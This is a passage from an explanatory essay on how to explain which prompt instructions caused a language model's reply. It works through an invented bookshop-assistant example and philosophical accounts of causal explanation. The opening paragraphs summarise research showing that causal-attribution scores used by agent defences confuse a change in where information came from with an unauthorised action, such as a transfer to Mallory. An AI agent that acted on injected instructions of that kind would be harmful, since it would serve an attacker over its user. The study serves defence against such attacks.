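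The score moved in the attack-like direction in all 24 cases with both scoring models, by an average of −1.18 with Llama and −1.01 with Gemma. The value whose source had changed accounted for 99.7 per cent of the shift with Llama and 96.4 per cent with Gemma, so the score correctly reflected where the information came from.

The score did contain some information about authority. An unauthorised action, such as a transfer to Mallory instead of Alice, scored as more attack-like than the authorised action that used the tool's value. The average difference was −0.53 with Llama and −0.46 with Gemma, smaller in both cases than the shift from the harmless change of source. The harmless change had the larger effect in 23 of 24 cases with Llama, but in only 14 with Gemma.

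The researchers supplied the unauthorised actions themselves, so the study doesn't show how often agents would choose them. It also doesn't show how often authorised actions depend on tools in practice, though an audit of 29 decisions in ordinary benchmark tasks suggests that some do. The user's text had the most influence in 75 per cent of cases when the user had supplied the required value, and in 17 per cent when the agent had to look it up.

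Some defences for agents use causal attribution to identify suspicious actions, but Ahad and colleagues conclude that these defences should check authority separately. Removing text and measuring how the action changes can't establish authority, which depends on who wrote the text and what that person may decide. An instruction's rank is useful only once its author is known. In the refund example, the owner has to find out who can add notes to an order and whether she has allowed them to promise refunds.

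## Which instructions should an explanation name?

By the end of her tests, the bookshop owner knows that at least four of her instructions affected the reply. The customer's request for French may have affected it too. So did the catalogue, because it lists *Middlemarch* as in stock, and the question, because a customer who hadn't asked about cost would probably not have received the telephone number. A full answer to "Why did it say that?" would list all of these, but people rarely want one. For example, they accept a spark as the explanation of a fire, although the fire also needed oxygen.

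Philosophers and psychologists have proposed several principles for choosing among causes. Each works well for some questions and gives bad advice about others.

### Why this and not that?

Many questions contain an unstated comparison. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton takes an example from the legal scholars Hart and Honoré. A peasant explains a famine in India by the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization explains it by the government's failure to store enough food. Lipton suggests they are answering different questions. The drought explains why India had a famine this year and not in other years, and the lack of stored food explains why India had one when other countries didn't.

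Lipton argues that explaining why one thing happened rather than another requires a cause that made the difference between them. Smith's syphilis explains why he and not Jones developed paresis (a late complication of the disease) only if Jones didn't have syphilis. Lewis had proposed an easier test, that the cause would not also have caused the alternative. Lewis's example was that he went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford because Monash invited him. Lipton objects that the invitation would pass this test even if Oxford had invited him too, though it then wouldn't explain his choice.

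The same objection applies if the owner asks why the customer got a telephone number rather than a price. The number's presence in the prompt helped cause a reply containing it and wouldn't have helped cause one containing the price. But the price was in the prompt too, so the number's presence doesn't explain why the model gave the number instead. The owner needs to know which instructions made the model treat the two differently.

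A different comparison can make the customer's question the right thing to name. If the owner asks why this customer got the number and the previous one didn't, the question explains the difference, since only one of them asked about cost. Her instructions can't explain it because both customers had the same system prompt.

However, comparing two replies can suggest a cause for a difference that was due to chance. Suppose one customer asks for French and gets it, and another doesn't ask and gets English. If the shop's instruction alone produces French 99 times in 100, the English reply was a rare exception, and asking for French would have changed the odds very little. Two real messages also usually differ in several ways, and Lipton leaves open what an explanation should say in that case. The owner can avoid both problems by changing one thing at a time and comparing how often the replies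 are in French.

### How much to include

An explanation should leave out anything that played no part. In an example from Halpern and Pearl, an arsonist drops a lit match in a forest and sneezes. The match and the sneeze together are sufficient for the fire, but the sneeze adds nothing. Goethals and colleagues give the example of telling a rejected applicant that a loan $16,000 smaller would have been approved. This explanation is short and tells the applicant what to change.

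This principle, minimality, is ambiguous when instructions are redundant. The smallest set of instructions that produces a property may differ from the smallest set that the owner has to delete to get rid of it:

| Pair of instructions | Smallest set that keeps prices out | Smallest set to delete to bring prices back |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions 3 and 4 (either is enough) | Either one | Both |
| The two category B lines (it takes both) | Both | Either one |

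An owner who wants a shorter prompt needs the middle column, and one who wants to quote prices needs the last.

*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) shows how the shortest true explanation can mislead. Bob comes home to find some of his milk gone. Two housemates, Charlie and Dana, each took some, and either amount alone would have depleted the carton. If a third housemate tells Bob that the milk is gone because Charlie took it, Bob will speak only to Charlie, and Dana may keep taking it.

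People also draw conclusions from what an explanation omits. In another of their examples, Bob arrives late and finds Charlie cross with him. He knows his lateness is one reason, but wonders whether Charlie is also cross about a forgotten birthday. When Alice says, "Because you were late", she tells him nothing new, but he can infer that the birthday didn't matter, since she would have mentioned it if it had. Similarly, if someone tells the owner that the price is missing because of instruction 3, she will probably conclude that instruction 4 had nothing to do with it.

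An explanation's level of detail matters as well as the number of causes it names. *Proportionality* (2021) describes the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck only at red targets. When she pecks at a scarlet target, "because it was red" is a better explanation than "because it was scarlet", which omits that she would have pecked at any other shade of red. Yablo calls the red colour the more proportional cause.

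The owner can find the right level of detail for the length limit by trying other limits. These results are invented:

| Length instruction | Replies under 40 words, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| "Keep replies under 40 words" | 92 |
| "Keep replies under 60 words" | 90 |
| "Keep replies under 150 words" | 31 |
| None | 11 |

It is more accurate to say that the replies are short because the limit is tight. If she attributes them to the limit being exactly 40 words, she will expect longer replies at 60, and if she thinks any limit would do, she will expect short replies even at 150.

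Applying proportionality too strictly would make explanations useless. *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* points out that one way of applying the principle rules out any simplification that loses information about the effect. Almost any rewording of an instruction shifts the model's probabilities slightly, so a strictly proportional explanation of a reply might have to repeat the whole instruction. *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* (Yablo, 2001) also warns against a distorted version of the principle that "would lay waste to all causal relations". In the bookshop example, a simpler explanation is worth ignoring the difference between 92 and 90.

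### Reliable causes and unusual ones

Urbaniak and colleagues imagine someone setting fire to a petrol station by dropping a lit match next to a fuel pump. In a second version, the person drops the match 200 feet from the station, and it lights the tail of a passing squirrel, which runs to the station and sets it on fire. The match is a cause of the fire in both versions, but only the first is likely to happen again in much the same way.

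The philosopher James Woodward argues that a causal relationship is more useful for controlling events if it still holds when other circumstances change. This is a reason to prefer stable causes in explanations, or at least to say where an unstable one applies. For example, instruction 4 should produce the telephone number whenever a customer asks about cost. The length limit shortens answers about books, but may not affect the answer to a customer who asks only whether the shop is open.

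Stability is a poor guide for explaining a particular incident. The length limit in Claude Code's prompt may have done harm only in combination with other changes to that prompt, but Anthropic was still right to name it, because users were working with the prompt that included all of those changes.

People also tend to name whatever was unusual and leave out normal conditions. Halpern and Pearl's measure of explanatory power helps to show why people don't mention oxygen when they explain a fire. A fact's explanatory power is the probability, judged before the outcome is known, that the outcome will occur with that fact as a cause. Oxygen is nearly always present and fires are rare, so oxygen has little power to explain a fire. If the telephone number appears in 98 per cent of replies with instruction 4 and in none without it, the instruction's power to explain the number is 0.98. If 98 per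 cent of replies are polite without "Be polite", that instruction's power to explain a polite reply is at most 0.02.

People prefer to cite unusual causes, but they prefer common ones when either of two causes would have been enough. Harding and colleagues explain this with a game in which the listener chooses one factor to change and wins if the outcome changes too. The circumstances vary from round to round, and common ones come up more often. A good explanation helps the listener choose well.

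Suppose the shop's request for French is in every prompt, and 2 per cent of customers also ask for French. Removing the shop's request changes the language for the 98 per cent of customers who haven't asked for French, while removing a customer's request never changes it, because the shop's is always there. So the shop's request, which is the normal one, is the better one to name.

Prices stay out of the output only when the prompt contains both category B lines. Suppose the ban on disclosing category B information is in every prompt, while the owner is trying out the definition that puts prices in category B in a tenth of them. Deleting the ban changes the outcome only in that tenth. A player who chooses the definition wins every round of the game, because deleting it brings prices back and adding it where it is missing keeps them out. The unusual line is therefore the better one to name.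 Harding and colleagues cite several experiments in which people favour unusual causes when both are needed and normal ones when either is enough.

The most unusual cause isn't always the best one to act on. A drought may be more unusual than low food reserves, but a government can do more about the reserves. Similarly, the owner might prefer to delete the old ban if other rules in her prompt rely on the new definition.

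### What the asker already knows

Halpern and Pearl define an explanation relative to what the person asking for it knows. In an example they borrow, Mr Johansson has lung cancer after years of work in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who knows about his job but not the dangers of asbestos needs to learn how the job is connected to the cancer, while someone who already knows the dangers needs to hear about the job.

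Their basic definition assumes that the asker knows how causes work and is uncertain only about the facts. Let $\mathcal{K}$ be the set of situations that she considers possible. A fact $X = x$ explains an event $E$ relative to $\mathcal{K}$ if:

- **EX1.** $E$ is true in every situation in $\mathcal{K}$, so she accepts that it happened.
- **EX2.** In every situation in $\mathcal{K}$ where $X = x$ is true, it meets the Halpern-Pearl conditions for a cause of $E$, except perhaps minimality.
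- **EX3.** No smaller part of $X = x$ satisfies EX2.
- **EX4.** $X = x$ is true in some situations in $\mathcal{K}$ and false in others, so she doesn't already know it.

The customer can't see the system prompt. When she asks why there is no price, she may think that the assistant doesn't have it or that the shop told the assistant not to give it. The shop's ban can explain the missing price to her because she didn't know about it. She and the shop both asked for French, but she already knows about her own request, so only the shop's can explain the language to her.

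The owner is in the opposite position. She wrote the system prompt and has read the customer's message, so she knows that every instruction was there, and under EX4 none of them can explain anything to her. She doesn't know which ones mattered. Halpern and Pearl have a more general definition that lets an explanation include information about how causes work, such as "either instruction is enough to keep prices out", but EX4 still requires the explanation to contain some fact that she didn't know.

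Harding and colleagues reject EX4 as a strict requirement. They describe a thatched house that burns down during a drought. Bob knows about the thatch and the drought, but not which of them can cause fires, and he is deciding whether to replace his own thatched roof. If the fire needed both, then naming the thatch and naming the drought rule out equally many possibilities, but only naming the thatch helps him to decide. They therefore measure an explanation by how much it improves the listener's choices:

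$$\text{goodness} = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \text{explanation})\,R(a) \;-\; \sum_a \pi(a \mid \text{no explanation})\,R(a)$$

Here $a$ is an action the listener can take, $\pi$ is the probability that she chooses it, and $R(a)$ is how well it would turn out.

This measure settles the conflict over the missing price. Suppose the owner wants prices back. By the rates given earlier, a price appears in 30 per cent of replies if she deletes only instruction 3, 10 per cent if she deletes only instruction 4, and 95 per cent if she deletes both. If she would have deleted only instruction 3 anyway, an explanation that names only that instruction has a goodness of zero, although it is true and short. An explanation that names both raises the share of replies with a price by 65 percentage points, which far outweighs the effort of reading a few extra words.

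The measure requires the explainer to know, or guess, what the listener wants to do. An owner who wants prices back in the replies and one who wants a shorter prompt may ask the same question about the same reply. If the explainer doesn't know which the owner wants, it is safest to say how the instructions combine, since that covers both.

### The bookshop reply explained

The owner runs the customer's question 100 times with each version of the prompt. All these counts are invented, and some have appeared before.

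| Property of the reply | Full prompt | One instruction deleted | All instructions for this property deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| In French | 100 | 97 without the shop's request, 99 without the customer's | 2 |
| Under 40 words | 92 | 11 without instruction 2 | 11 |
| Telephone number | 98 | 0 without instruction 4 | 0 |
| No price | 97 | 70 without instruction 3, 90 without instruction 4 | 5 |
| Polite | 99 | 98 without instruction 5 | 98 |

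An explanation written for her might read:

> The reply was in French because you and the customer both asked for French. The requests were redundant, since either would almost certainly have been enough alone. When the two requests name different languages, the model follows yours 84 times in 100 and the customer's 12 times. Among your instructions, only the tight word limit (instruction 2) made the reply short, and a limit of 60 words would have much the same effect. The reply gave the telephone number because the customer asked about cost and instruction 4 sends such questions to the telephone line. No other instruction contains the number. The reply left out the price because of instructions 3 and 4, which are largely redundant. If you want the assistant to quote prices, you would need to delete both. You would then lose the telephone number too, unless you added it back in a line that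 doesn't mention cost. The reply was polite because this model is polite by default, so "Be polite" had little or no effect. The refund instruction had no effect here because nobody complained, but it works when somebody does, so it is worth keeping.

The customer needs much less detail. If she asks about the price, she only needs to know that the shop has its assistant give a telephone number instead of quoting prices. Telling her this also corrects any impression that the assistant didn't have the price.

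The shop and the customer both asked for French, so the shop's higher rank doesn't show that its request alone produced the French. Deleting the customer's request could reveal little, because the shop's request alone gives French 99 times in 100. The owner can be fairly confident that the length limit shortened this reply, since the probability that it would have been longer without the limit is at least 0.88 if the measured rates are accurate. She knows less about why the price is missing, because the counts don't show whether either instruction alone would have been enough to remove it from this reply, or which took effect first. All the counts come from one question and one model.

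An explanation based on compliance would list all seven instructions and correctly report that the reply satisfied each one. It would look more thorough, but an owner who read it would assume that "Be polite" had made the reply polite and that the ban on prices had kept the price out. If she then deleted the ban to bring prices back, 70 out of 100 replies would still not contain a price.
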